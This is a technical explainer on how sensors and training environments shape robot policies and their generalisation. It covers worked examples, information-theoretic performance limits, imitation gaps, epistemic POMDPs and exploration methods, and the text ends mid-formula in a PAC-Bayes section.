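# How sensors and training environments shape robot behaviour, and how well that behaviour carries over to new places

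## How sensors and training shape what a robot does

In robot learning, a machine acquires its behaviour from examples or practice instead of following instructions an engineer wrote for every case. Engineers use it to make legged robots walk, arms handle objects and cars drive themselves. Most of these robots end up working somewhere other than where they learned. For example, an arm trained in a laboratory may work in a kitchen, and a car trained in one city may drive in another. How well the behaviour carries over depends heavily on which sensors and training environments the engineer chooses. Adding more sensors or environments often but not always helps, and an extra sensor sometimes makes a robot perform worse in a new place.

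### States, observations and policies

The *state* is the full situation of the robot and its surroundings. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it more exactly as the smallest set of variables that, together with the robot's later commands, determines everything that happens next. Which variables it includes depends on the task. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city traffic, but the designer of a racing car also has to include the engine, tyres and suspension.

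A robot generally works from an *observation*, its sensor readings at one moment, rather than from the state itself. These readings usually leave out part of the state. For example, a satellite positioning receiver gives a robot's location but not its heading. Roboticists use the term *partial observability* for cases where observations do not determine the state.

*Proprioception* is sensing of the robot's own body, such as its joint angles, motor speed and wheel rotation. *Exteroception* is sensing of the surroundings with cameras, depth sensors or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Proprioceptive sensors tend to be more dependable. For example, a wheel encoder shines light through slits in a spinning disc and counts the pulses, and Gammelli and colleagues note that engineers often treat it as perfectly accurate because its errors are much smaller than those elsewhere in the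 system. Data from cameras and other exteroceptive sensors needs more interpretation, and its quality varies with conditions such as lighting.

The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones, into actions. It can be as simple as a lookup table. In much current research it is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

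### A sensor as a function

Ignoring noise, a sensor is a function h that assigns one observation, y = h(x), to each state x. The function usually can't be inverted, because many states can give the same reading. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (Tiwari, Sakcak and colleagues, 2022) compares sensors by the preimage of each reading, which is the set of states that produce it. The preimages divide all possible states into classes, and the sensor cannot distinguish between states in the same class. A contact switch on a bumper makes only two classes, touching and not touching.

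A policy π that uses only the present observation chooses the action π(h(x)), where h(x) is what the sensor reports in state x. If two states give the same observation, so that h(x₁) = h(x₂), the robot responds to both in the same way, and no amount of training changes this. If the policy chooses actions at random, the probability of each action is still the same in both states. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) uses this idea to derive a numerical upper limit on how well any policy can perform with a given sensor.

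Memory can help a robot distinguish situations that look the same to its sensors. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) describes what the robot must track as an *information state*, the set of all states it could be in given everything it has done and sensed so far. This set starts with every possible initial state. Each action replaces the states in the set with all the states they could have led to, except those that do not fit the new observation. If two situations give identical readings now but gave different readings earlier, their information states can differ, and a policy with memory can treat them differently.

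Preimages also show when one sensor can replace another. Sensor h₁ can replace h₂ if some function g recovers the second reading from the first, h₂ = g(h₁), which happens when the classes of h₁ subdivide those of h₂. An ideal range finder facing a wall can replace a contact switch, because a distance of zero means contact, but the switch cannot replace the range finder. A robot with the range finder can therefore follow every rule it could follow with the switch, and many more, some of them bad.

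Coarse classes can be an advantage. Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, give the example of grasping an apple without looking, which feels much the same at a shop counter as at a kitchen table. This is an *invariance*, meaning that the observation or the action stays the same when something in the world changes. A policy that works by touch doesn't have to learn this invariance, while a policy that works from a camera has to learn to ignore the counter, the table and the light. Coarse classes are harmful when the robot should respond to something it cannot sense.

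### How a robot learns its policy

The *training environment* is the set of places, objects and conditions a robot learned in, simulated or real. Two methods dominate what happens there.

In *imitation learning* the robot copies recorded demonstrations, often from a person steering it by remote control. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats the recording as pairs of situations and the actions the expert took in them. Training adjusts the policy's internal numbers to shrink the difference between its actions and the expert's, measured for instance by the average squared error. Nobody has to define success as a formula. However, the expert visits only some situations, so small errors carry the robot into situations that have no examples, and there the errors grow. In a remedy called DAgger, the policy controls the robot, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the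 robot reached, and the policy is trained again on the enlarged set. Gammelli and colleagues also point out that a demonstration contains much that is irrelevant to the task, so the learner has to work out which parts to copy.

In *reinforcement learning*, the robot learns by trying actions rather than by being shown what to do. It receives a numerical reward and changes its policy to raise the expected total, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, and the robot must sometimes try actions that may turn out badly. Much of this training therefore happens in simulation, where crashes do no damage.

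*LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, notes that researchers increasingly train large general-purpose robot models by imitation, because it requires no reward design and avoids the risks of exploration. Researchers also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares three ways of training a vision-language-action model to pick up and place objects. All three had similar success under familiar conditions. With unfamiliar objects or starting positions, success dropped sharply for the policy trained only on real demonstrations. It dropped less for a policy also trained on simulated demonstrations, and least for one that added reinforcement learning in simulation.

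Three policies with about the same score thus turned out to be quite different. This can happen because both methods evaluate a policy only on what it does in the situations that training contains, so two policies that act the same way in those situations get the same evaluation, however much they differ elsewhere.

### An invented example: the dock in the corridor

In this invented example, two robots must each learn to drive down a straight corridor and stop at a charging dock. Throughout training, the dock is 6 metres from the start. The odometer robot's only sensor is a wheel odometer, which measures how far it has rolled. The camera robot has the same odometer and a forward-facing camera.

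Two numbers describe the state: x, the distance the robot has covered, and d, the distance from the start to the dock. The odometer is the function h(x, d) = x, so it reads 6 metres in every state with x = 6, wherever the dock is. Only one of those states occurs in training, the one with d = 6, so the reading seems to determine the full state. The odometer robot learns to stop at 6 metres and docks every time during training.

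The camera robot also docks every time, but it may have learned either to stop when the dock fills the image or to stop at 6 metres and ignore the image. Both rules give the same action in every state that training contains, so they fit the demonstrations equally well and earn the same reward.

If the dock is moved to 8 metres, the odometer robot stops 2 metres short, and so does the camera robot if it learned to go by distance. Stopping at 6 metres was a *shortcut*, a rule that works in training because of an accidental regularity and fails when that regularity disappears. Removing the camera robot's odometer would not rule out shortcuts, because the robot could instead learn to stop at a poster on the wall at the 6-metre mark. Hsu and colleagues measured similar failures on robot arms.

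If the dock is fixed, the robot could do without sensors and run its motors for the right number of seconds. A fixed sequence of actions like this is an *open-loop policy*. Majumdar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a drone flies among obstacles whose positions vary so little that one sequence of actions always avoids them. Even an extremely noisy depth sensor is then good enough. Training in such an environment does not favour a policy that uses its sensors.

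Suppose instead that the dock stands at 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 metres in training, equally often. Stopping at any fixed reading now succeeds in one run out of five. The camera robot scores far better by using the image, so training pushes it towards the rule that will also work elsewhere. The odometer robot cannot learn that rule, because its readings do not depend on d until it arrives. It can learn to creep forward until it touches the dock. At contact the wheels stop turning, assuming they do not slip, and the odometer shows the same number twice in a row although the motor is on. The robot has to remember the previous reading to detect this. Its information state starts with five possible dock positions, shrinks to three once the robot has rolled past 5 metres without contact, and shrinks to one at contact.

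Creeping is slow, so if the reward also favours speed, the odometer robot does better to drive fast for nearly 4 metres and creep from there. This is safe in training because no dock stood closer than 4 metres. Variation in training removed another regularity but left this one in place, so the robot rams a dock at 3 metres, although it finds one at 12 metres, a distance that training also never included.

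Two ideas from the corridor example also apply to real robots. First, a robot's sensors determine which rules it can learn, so the odometer robot cannot learn the camera robot's rule, however it is trained. Second, the training environment determines which of those rules score well enough for the robot to learn them. Stopping at 6 metres scores perfectly with a fixed dock but poorly with a moving one. The value of a sensor therefore depends on the training environment, and vice versa. A camera may add nothing for a robot that only encounters the fixed dock, and a robot without a camera that trains with varied docks learns to move slowly and carefully rather than to look for the dock.

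### Generalisation and adaptation

Moving the dock is a *distribution shift*, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, deliberately creates such shifts while keeping the task and the test of success the same. It treats shifts that are in place before a run begins separately from changes that occur during the run. The difference matters in the corridor, where a robot that looks once at the start and then drives without looking again can cope with a dock that someone moved overnight, but not with one that someone pushes back while the robot is driving.

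*Generalisation* is success in conditions absent from training, and it is *zero-shot* when the robot does no further learning. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the label for each version of an environment its context. In the corridor, the context would be the dock's distance. Researchers train the policy on one set of contexts and test it on another. The generalisation gap is the policy's average reward on the training set minus its average on the testing set. If each successful docking earns one point, the robot that learned to stop at 6 metres has a gap of 1 − 0 = 1 when the dock is at 8 metres in the test. The gap is misleading on its own, because a robot that moves at random and almost never docks has a gap close to zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging a policy first by its performance in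 testing.

They also doubt that any method improves generalisation everywhere, since one that helps in some settings may hurt in others. If a new building had two identical docks and only the one at 6 metres worked, the robot with the shortcut would do better than the robot that looks. Anyone who calls one rule the right one is assuming something about which changes the robot will meet.

*Adaptation* is a change in the robot's behaviour during use, based on what it encounters. An odometer robot that trained on docks 4 to 6 metres away and creeps forward until it reaches one at 8 metres has generalised. If it drives briskly to 7.5 metres on its second trip because it remembers where the dock was, it has adapted. Kirk and colleagues point out that this need not change the policy itself, since a policy that takes in its own history can adjust without further training. Other robots continue training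 in the new place, and success after that training no longer counts as zero-shot.

Practice of that kind fixes some failures but not others. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that success rates on five tasks, such as putting a moka pot on a stove, were 76 to 97 per cent under familiar conditions and 0 per cent after a shift in the state. With further reinforcement learning, the robot could handle shifts that called for no new behaviour, but not those that required a new grasp or strategy. A score of 0 in a new setting can therefore mean either that the robot needs a little more practice or that it lacks the skill.

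### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on when sensing and varied training help comes from several kinds of work. Theoretical work can prove limits on what any policy could achieve with a given sensor or training, but only for the mathematical model it assumes. In simulation, researchers can change only the sensor or only the training environment, so simulation is the best place to look for causes. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, argues that some mismatch between training environments and the real world is inevitable, so simulation results still need to be checked on hardware. Experiments with walking robots and robot arms provide that check, usually with fewer trials and less control over what varies. Studies of large training sets can show how fast success in new places rises as the training covers more places and objects. Driverless cars meet conditions that no experimenter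 chose, but different companies' cars differ in sensors, software and territory all at once, so their record shows how well a whole system performs and seldom which part is responsible for the result.

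## Theory: the limit a sensor sets on performance

A robot that does badly in a new place may need better training, or it may lack the sensors for the job. The upper limit on performance that Majumdar and colleagues derived helps distinguish these cases, because it holds regardless of the size of the policy's neural network or how long it trains. Their motivating example was the dispute over camera-only driverless cars.

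### The limit for a single decision

Take a robot that reads its sensor once, acts once and receives a reward r(x, a) between 0 and 1, where x is the state and a is the action. The calculation starts with the best open-loop reward, the highest average the robot could get by choosing one action in advance and never consulting the sensor:

R⊥ = maxₐ E[r(x, a)]

The next quantity is the information that the sensor provides about the state. The standard measure is the mutual information,

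I = E[ln( p(y | x) / p(y) )]

where p(y | x) is the probability of the reading y in state x and p(y) is its probability overall. If every reading is equally likely in every state, the ratio is always 1 and I is 0. The unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss carries ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

A measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence then converts information into reward. It describes how far apart two probability distributions are. For two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, it is

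D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is 0 when p = q and grows as p moves away from q. The inverse, D⁻¹(q | c), is the largest p whose divergence from q is at most c. Majumdar and colleagues proved that

R* ≤ D⁻¹(R⊥ | I)

where R* is the best average reward that any policy can get with the sensor. They call the right-hand side the *task-relevant information potential*, because it depends on the task through R⊥ as well as on the sensor through I.

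This limit follows from comparing the real situation with a scrambled one, in which the sensor gives each reading just as often but independently of the state. No policy can beat R⊥ in the scrambled situation, because the readings are useless there. The mutual information I is the divergence between the two situations. Calculating a reward from the state and the reading cannot make the situations easier to tell apart, so I limits how much their average rewards can differ.

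The limit equals R⊥ if the sensor gives no information, and it rises with both R⊥ and I. For the drone whose obstacles hardly vary, R⊥ is already close to 1, which is why a very noisy sensor is good enough. The theorem also holds for a family of other divergences, each with its own measure of information. Each divergence gives a valid limit, so one can calculate several and use the lowest.

### A worked example: left or right

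Suppose an object lies to the left or the right of a robot arm. The arm scores 1 if it reaches to the correct side and 0 otherwise. Its sensor gives the correct side 80 per cent of the time, whichever side the object is on.

If both sides are equally likely, R⊥ is 0.5. The uncertainty that remains after a reading is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.500 nats. The information is ln 2 minus this uncertainty, so I ≈ 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats. The limit is the largest p for which D(p‖0.5) is at most 0.193. Since D(0.8‖0.5) = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193, the limit is 0.80. An arm that always follows its sensor scores 0.80, so the limit can be reached in this case.

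Now suppose the object is on the left 90 per cent of the time. An arm that follows its sensor still scores 0.80, but one that always reaches left scores 0.90. The best policy ignores the sensor, because the object is more likely to be on the left even when the sensor reads right. The sensor reads right with the object on the left in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of runs, and with the object on the right in only 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent.

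The limit is much less tight here. I falls to 0.073 nats, because the object's position is easier to guess and there is less left to learn. The largest p for which D(p‖0.9) is at most 0.073 is about 0.99, well above the achievable 0.90. Total variation, another divergence in the family, lowers the limit to 0.96. The sensor does provide some information, since a reading of right raises the chance that the object is on the right from 10 to 31 per cent. The formula includes this information even though no reading is strong enough to change what the arm should do.

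If the arm trains in this lopsided setting and then moves to a place where both sides are equally likely, it scores 0.50, although its sensor could support 0.80. The sensor still works, but the arm has learned to ignore it, because always choosing the more common side scored 0.90 in training and following the sensor scored 0.80. Engineers could not spot this problem from the training score alone, since ignoring the sensor raises it. An arm trained for the highest score will ignore its sensor whenever the share of training objects on the more common side exceeds the sensor's accuracy. Engineers could prevent this by balancing the training runs or by fitting a sensor that is more than 90 per cent accurate.

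### Several steps, and three simulated tasks

Most tasks take many decisions, and each action affects what the robot senses later. Majumdar and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from the last step. For each sequence of actions that the robot could have carried out blindly before step t, they calculate how likely it is to be in each state and how much one reading would reveal. They then find the action with the highest total of average reward at this step and limit for the steps that follow. This total, R̄⊥ₜ, takes the place of R⊥ in the formula. If the task has T steps, the limit from step t onwards is

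R̄ₜ = (T − t) · D⁻¹( R̄⊥ₜ / (T − t) | I(yₜ; xₜ) )

Dividing by the number of remaining steps keeps the reward between 0 and 1, as the single-step theorem requires. At t = 0, the formula gives the limit for the whole task.

One of their test cases, the lava problem, has five cells in a row, with a goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. The robot starts in any of the other four cells with equal probability and has a noisy sensor that reports which cell it is in. At each of five steps it earns 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. The open-loop sequence "left, right, right" reaches the goal from every starting cell. A robot that starts between the goal and the lava reaches the goal on the first move and stays there. A robot that starts to the left of the goal moves to the left-hand wall, then reaches the goal in two moves to the right. This policy earns 3.425 on average.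 The calculated limit for a sensor that reports cells completely at random is only slightly higher, at 3.5. The policy does well without using the sensor partly because the first move left puts the robot against the wall, whichever of the two left-hand cells it started in.

In the ball-catching task, a robot slides along the ground to stay under a falling ball. At each of five steps it earns a reward of 1 if it is directly underneath, less if it is further away, and nothing at half a metre or more. No open-loop policy does well, because the ball is equally likely to drift left or right. The sensor gives noisy estimates of the ball's position and velocity, and the researchers varied the noise. At noise level 1, the error in horizontal speed has a standard deviation of 0.75 metres per second, while the ball's horizontal speed has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so it is hard to tell from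 a single reading which way the ball is going. A standard controller with a noiseless sensor scored above the limit for noise level 1, so no policy can fully compensate for that much noise.

The third task is closer to real robotics. A robot chooses one of ten preset manoeuvres to get past six randomly placed cylinders, and it scores 1 if it avoids a collision. Its depth sensor measures distances along several rays, with random errors, and sometimes misses an obstacle altogether. With 5 rays, no policy can average more than 0.79, a limit estimated from samples with 95 per cent confidence. A neural network with 50 rays scored about 0.86 on layouts it had not seen in training, which shows that the denser sensor is better for this task. Similarly, a network with a sensor range of 1.5 metres scored above the limit for a range of 0.9 metres. If the network with 50 rays had scored only 0.75, the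 comparison would have been inconclusive, because the denser sensor might still have been better and the network poorly trained.

These limits apply only to the distribution of obstacles, balls or starting cells used to calculate them, so a limit for the training environment may be wrong for a new place. The method also needs an accurate model of the sensor's errors and a finite list of actions. Because it goes through every possible sequence of actions, it quickly becomes impractical as tasks get longer.

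### Why the limit is often loose

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, identify a systematic weakness in the multi-step limit. The limit measures how much a reading would reveal to a robot that has been moving blindly. For example, a car steered blindly could be anywhere on the road, so one reading of its position reveals a lot, whereas a well-steered car stays near the middle of its lane and a reading mostly confirms that. The method therefore overestimates the information a good policy receives from the sensor, and this error is largest where sensing helps most.

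Their own method uses costs rather than rewards, so it gives a lower limit on cost. Suppose a policy has an average cost of J. To achieve this, it must keep the state close to the target, which caps the information the sensor can supply. With only that much information, no policy can have an average cost below some value Φ(J). A higher J lets the state move further from the target, which raises the cap and lowers Φ(J). J therefore equals Φ(J) at exactly one value, and no policy can have a lower average cost than that.

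One test of the new limit used a simulated car that followed a figure of eight and sensed its position but not its heading. With little sensor noise, the new limit was about 10 per cent of a standard controller's cost. A limit based on blind motion was negative, and therefore uninformative, because costs are never below zero. On a simpler problem whose best possible cost is known, the new limit was more than half of that cost when the noise had a standard deviation of about 2, and more than 80 per cent at about 10. Even the new limit can therefore be far below the best achievable cost when the sensor is good.

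Theory also gives a minimum amount of information that a sensor must supply to control an unstable system, which drifts away from its target unless something corrects it. If an error doubles at every step, the minimum is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats per step. The sensor in the left-right example supplies at most 0.193 nats per reading, so it would need at least four readings per step. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) derives a minimum of this type for sensors whose readings may be nonlinear functions of the state.

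### Ranking sensors without a task

These limits let us compare sensors for one task in one environment. An older approach ranks sensors for all tasks at once, by whether one can simulate the other, as a range finder can simulate a contact switch. O'Kane and LaValle (2006), in *On Comparing the Power of Robots*, used this idea to compare whole robots, motors as well as sensors. In one of their examples, localisation, a robot has to work out where it is in a building whose floor plan it knows. A robot with a compass and a contact sensor can do this, but no algorithm can solve the problem if the compass is replaced by an angular odometer, which measures only how far the robot has turned.

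Most pairs of sensors cannot be ranked this way, as LaValle points out in *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces* (2009). A compass and a contact switch, for example, cannot simulate each other, because neither sensor's classes of indistinguishable states subdivide the other's. There are 15 ways to divide four states into classes, and therefore 15 different noiseless sensors. Of the 105 possible pairs of these sensors, 60 cannot be ranked. With five states, this rises to 1,020 of 1,326 pairs.

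Noisy sensors are also hard to rank. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) counts one source of information as more informative than another only if it allows results at least as good whatever the goal. Equivalently, one could imitate the less informative source by adding noise to the more informative one. The 80 per cent sensor from the left-right example ranks above a 70 per cent sensor, because randomly reversing one in six of the first sensor's readings makes them correct 70 per cent of the time.

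But suppose the alternative is a one-sided sensor, which always reads left when the object is on the left but reads right for only 60 per cent of objects on the right. Where 90 per cent of objects are on the left, an arm that follows the one-sided sensor scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, while the best policy with the 80 per cent sensor scores 0.90. Where only 40 per cent are on the left, the best score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 with the one-sided sensor and 0.80 with the 80 per cent sensor. Neither sensor is better everywhere, so the best one for the training environment may be the wrong one for the place where the robot will work.

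If a robot must succeed every time rather than on average, its least informative reading matters most. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (Zhang and Shell, 2021) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal only by turning left at one junction and right at another. If it could get the same reading at both junctions, it has no safe choice, however precise its other readings are.

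### Copying a teacher that senses more

All of these results concern what a robot could achieve with its sensors. They do not predict the policy it will learn, which can fall far short of the limit. One common cause in imitation learning is a teacher that has information the robot lacks. In simulation, for example, a program can compute the teacher's actions from a complete map, and engineers train many legged robots to copy teachers with this sort of advantage. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the teacher's and student's policies the *imitation gap*.

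The main example is a game called PoisonedDoors. In the version tested, a robot chooses one of four doors. The first door is locked. Entering the correct ten-digit code earns 1 point, and a wrong code earns 0. The code is the same every time, but the robot has to learn it. The other three doors are unlocked. In each run, a randomly chosen one of these earns 2 points, and the other two lose 2 points each. A robot that cannot tell these three apart does best to learn the code and score 1 every time.

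The teacher knows which door is worth 2 points and always opens it. The student sees the teacher open each of the three unlocked doors equally often, but can't tell from its own observations which one is worth 2 points. So it learns to pick one of the three at random, which earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67 on average. It also never sees the teacher use the locked door, which is the best choice for a robot with the student's sensors.

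Weihs and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If o is the student's observation, perfect imitation gives the policy

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(x) | the student observes o]

The student averages the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to the student, weighted by how often each occurs in training. If the teacher goes left in half of these cases and right in the other half, the student goes each way with 50% probability.

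This averaging can also prevent a student from learning to look for the information it lacks. In another of their examples, the student starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end and can see only nearby cells. The student should walk in one direction until it sees the end, then turn back if the goal is not there. But the teacher can see the goal from the start and walks straight to it, left in half the runs and right in the other half. The student therefore learns to move left or right at random at each step. If each end is 10 cells away and the student sees 1 cell ahead, walking straight would bring an end into view after 9 steps, while moving at random would take 81 steps on average.

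An experiment with a light switch shows this more clearly. The student had to cross a 25-by-25 grid with ten rivers of lava, for a maximum score of 1. With the lights on, imitation scored 0.88. In a dark version, the student saw nothing until it used an action that switched on the lights for the rest of the run. The teacher planned its route from the full map and didn't need the light, so its actions gave the student no reason to try the switch. In this version, imitation, reinforcement learning and the standard combinations of the two all scored 0.

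As a remedy, Weihs and colleagues propose a method called ADVISOR, which has the student imitate the teacher only where imitation is possible. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using the student's observations, and measures the divergence d between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's. The student's training objective in each situation is then

w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss), where w = e^(−αd)

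The constant α sets how quickly the weight on imitation, w, falls as d grows. When the student chooses a door, the auxiliary policy gives each unlocked door a probability of one third, while the teacher is certain, so d = ln 3. If α is 4, w is 3⁻⁴ ≈ 0.01, and the student learns almost entirely from reward. At the locked door, the correct code never changes, so the auxiliary policy can learn it and d becomes small. The student can therefore learn the code by imitation and the choice of door by trial and error.

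In the PoisonedDoors experiment, imitation alone scored −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the reward for choosing the locked door and entering a wrong code. Standard combinations of the two reached −0.17, and ADVISOR reached the best achievable score of 1. ADVISOR also scored 0.80 on the dark lava grid. Its advantage was smaller or absent on more realistic simulated tasks. When the robot had to reach a given position in a building, ADVISOR succeeded in 88 per cent of runs, compared with 79 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. When the robot had to find a type of object, ADVISOR succeeded in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. Most of the experiments tested navigation in simulation, where a program can easily compute the shortest path for the teacher, so they do not show how well the method works for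 handling objects.

The training environment also affects whether anyone notices an imitation gap. If the third door were worth 2 points in every training run, the student could copy the teacher perfectly and score 2 each time. In a new place where the good door varies, the student would keep opening the third door and average −0.67, the same score it would get by guessing.

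## Theory: why an unseen environment is a harder problem

In a new place, a robot may perform well below what its sensors allow because it does not know how to interpret what it senses. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always marks the right enclosure.

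In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training for the highest reward teaches it to use the map. But new zoos have maps that look different, and if the robot misreads one in five of them, it would do better there by looking through the windows. The map contains the full answer, so the robot's sensors give it all the information it needs. It would misread some new maps because it saw too few in training to learn how to read them all.

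### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues treat the unfamiliar environment as a hidden part of the state. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the robot observes the full state and each action leads to a new state and a reward with fixed probabilities. In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the robot receives only observations, which may not reveal the full state.

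After training on data D, many processes M are still possible. They agree about the training environments and differ elsewhere. Let P(M | D) be the probability of each one given the training data. The *epistemic POMDP*, named for the robot's lack of knowledge, works as follows:

1. Each run begins with a random draw of one process M from P(M | D), which stays fixed until the run ends.
2. The full state is the pair (M, s), where s is the ordinary state of the robot and its surroundings.
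3. The robot observes s but not M.
4. The robot acts, and M determines the next s and the reward.

A policy's score in the epistemic POMDP is its average over the possible processes:

J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

where J_M(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in process M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the policy's expected reward in use, provided that the probabilities assumed before training were right. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is then also the best policy for the unseen environment.

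Engineers cannot calculate this policy for a real robot, because nobody can write down the correct probability of every possible kitchen, but they can still learn from its general form. The best policy for a POMDP usually needs memory, and the best policy without memory often has to choose actions at random. The same is therefore true of the best policies for a robot in a new place, even if its sensors report the full state.

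### A worked example: two doors

Suppose a robot has to leave a building that has two doors, A and B. One is the exit and the other is locked, and a sign shows which is the exit. The robot learned to read every sign in its training buildings, but the sign in this new building is in an unfamiliar style. Given the robot's training, the exit is door A with probability 0.6 and door B with probability 0.4. The robot can try the doors any number of times.

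A robot that always tries door A gets out 60 per cent of the time and otherwise pulls at a locked door for ever. Ordinary training can easily produce this policy, because the robot's first choice always worked in training and it never had to respond to a locked door.

A robot without memory does better by choosing at random. If it tries A with probability q each time, the average number of tries is

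0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q)

Ghosh and colleagues show that the best probabilities for trying A and B are proportional to the square roots of the chances that each is correct. The robot should therefore try A with probability q = √0.6/(√0.6 + √0.4) ≈ 0.55. It then needs about 1.98 tries on average, barely fewer than the 2 needed with a coin toss. A robot that remembers its first attempt can try A and then B, which takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 tries on average.

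If we add a window that shows where the exit is, and looking through it takes 0.2 times as long as a try, looking first reduces the average to the equivalent of 1.2 tries. But looking wastes time in any building where the robot already knows the exit, so training in such buildings discourages it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under uncertainty can consist entirely of actions that would be wrong in every possible environment.

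They also prove that a policy can be the best one in almost every possible environment and still do worse on average than acting at random. For example, an action might earn 1 point in 99 per cent of buildings and lose 200 points in the rest. Its average score is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, and a robot that takes the action at random half the time loses half as much on average. The difficulty disappears only if a single policy is best in all the environments that remain possible.

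### The image-guessing experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a standard algorithm fails in this way by turning image classification into a task with repeated guesses. A program received a picture of an item of clothing and had to pick its category from a list of ten. It lost 1 point for each wrong guess and kept guessing at the same picture until it was right or had used 20 guesses. They trained the program on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

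On new pictures, DQN either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer every time. Two other versions, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the categories from most to least likely, performed as well as DQN in training and better on new pictures. After a wrong first guess, DQN makes 20 mistakes, whereas guessing at random leads to about 9 on average and working through the categories leads to at most 9.

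If the program had only one guess per picture, always choosing the most likely category would be the right policy. The problem arises because the task continues after a mistake. Most robot tasks do too, as when a robot tries again to pick up an object after a failed grasp.

### Training robots to explore

Ghosh and colleagues proposed an early remedy called LEEP, which trains several policies and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It trains each policy on a different random selection of the training environments and penalises it for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one of two policies always chooses door A and the other always chooses door B, the combined policy chooses each door half the time. If both always choose A, the combined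 policy does too.

The LEEP experiments used four member policies and Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in three of four games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's performance on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

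LEEP acts partly at random where its members disagree, which is a slow way to search a maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, instead trained a separate policy to visit as many different places as possible. With 200 training mazes, this policy scored only 1.7 per cent lower in new mazes than in the training ones, while a policy trained to reach the goal scored 38.8 per cent lower. Their method, ExpGen, follows the goal-seeking policies when they agree and switches to the exploration policy when they disagree. It solved 83 per cent of new mazes, compared with 66 per cent for the best earlier method.

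Memory alone does not produce this kind of exploration. In another test, the same researchers trained a policy with memory on 128 mazes without showing it the walls or the goal. It succeeded in 85 per cent of runs in those mazes but did no better than a random policy in new ones. Such a policy can move around until it recognises a training maze, then follow the route it has memorised. Hiding what differs between training environments therefore does not stop a robot from memorising them.

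Human demonstrators can also teach exploration if they know less about the task. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people steer a real robot arm to insert pegs into holes while a mask hid the hole's shape in the camera image. These people explored more than fully informed demonstrators. A robot trained on unmasked images of their attempts handled new shapes better than one trained to copy the informed demonstrators.

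This is because, in their theory, one part of the error on new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I is the information the demonstrator has about the specific task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving I reduces this part as much as doubling m. Reducing I helps only if the demonstrator can still finish the task, and the proof assumes a finite list of actions, which a robot arm does not have.

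Exploration is also riskier for a robot than for a program in a maze game, because a robot that opens the wrong door could fall down a staircase. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which uses the epistemic POMDP to train policies from recorded data, likewise treats exploration during use as a drawback.

### How many training environments are enough

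Uncertainty about new environments shrinks as the robot trains in more of them. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, derived a guarantee of how close the training results are to the results in new environments. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let the cost of a run be between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The robot picks its policy at random from a distribution P, which engineers choose after seeing N training environments. They must also have fixed a starting distribution P₀ before seeing any. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

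C_new ≤ C_train + √[ (D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

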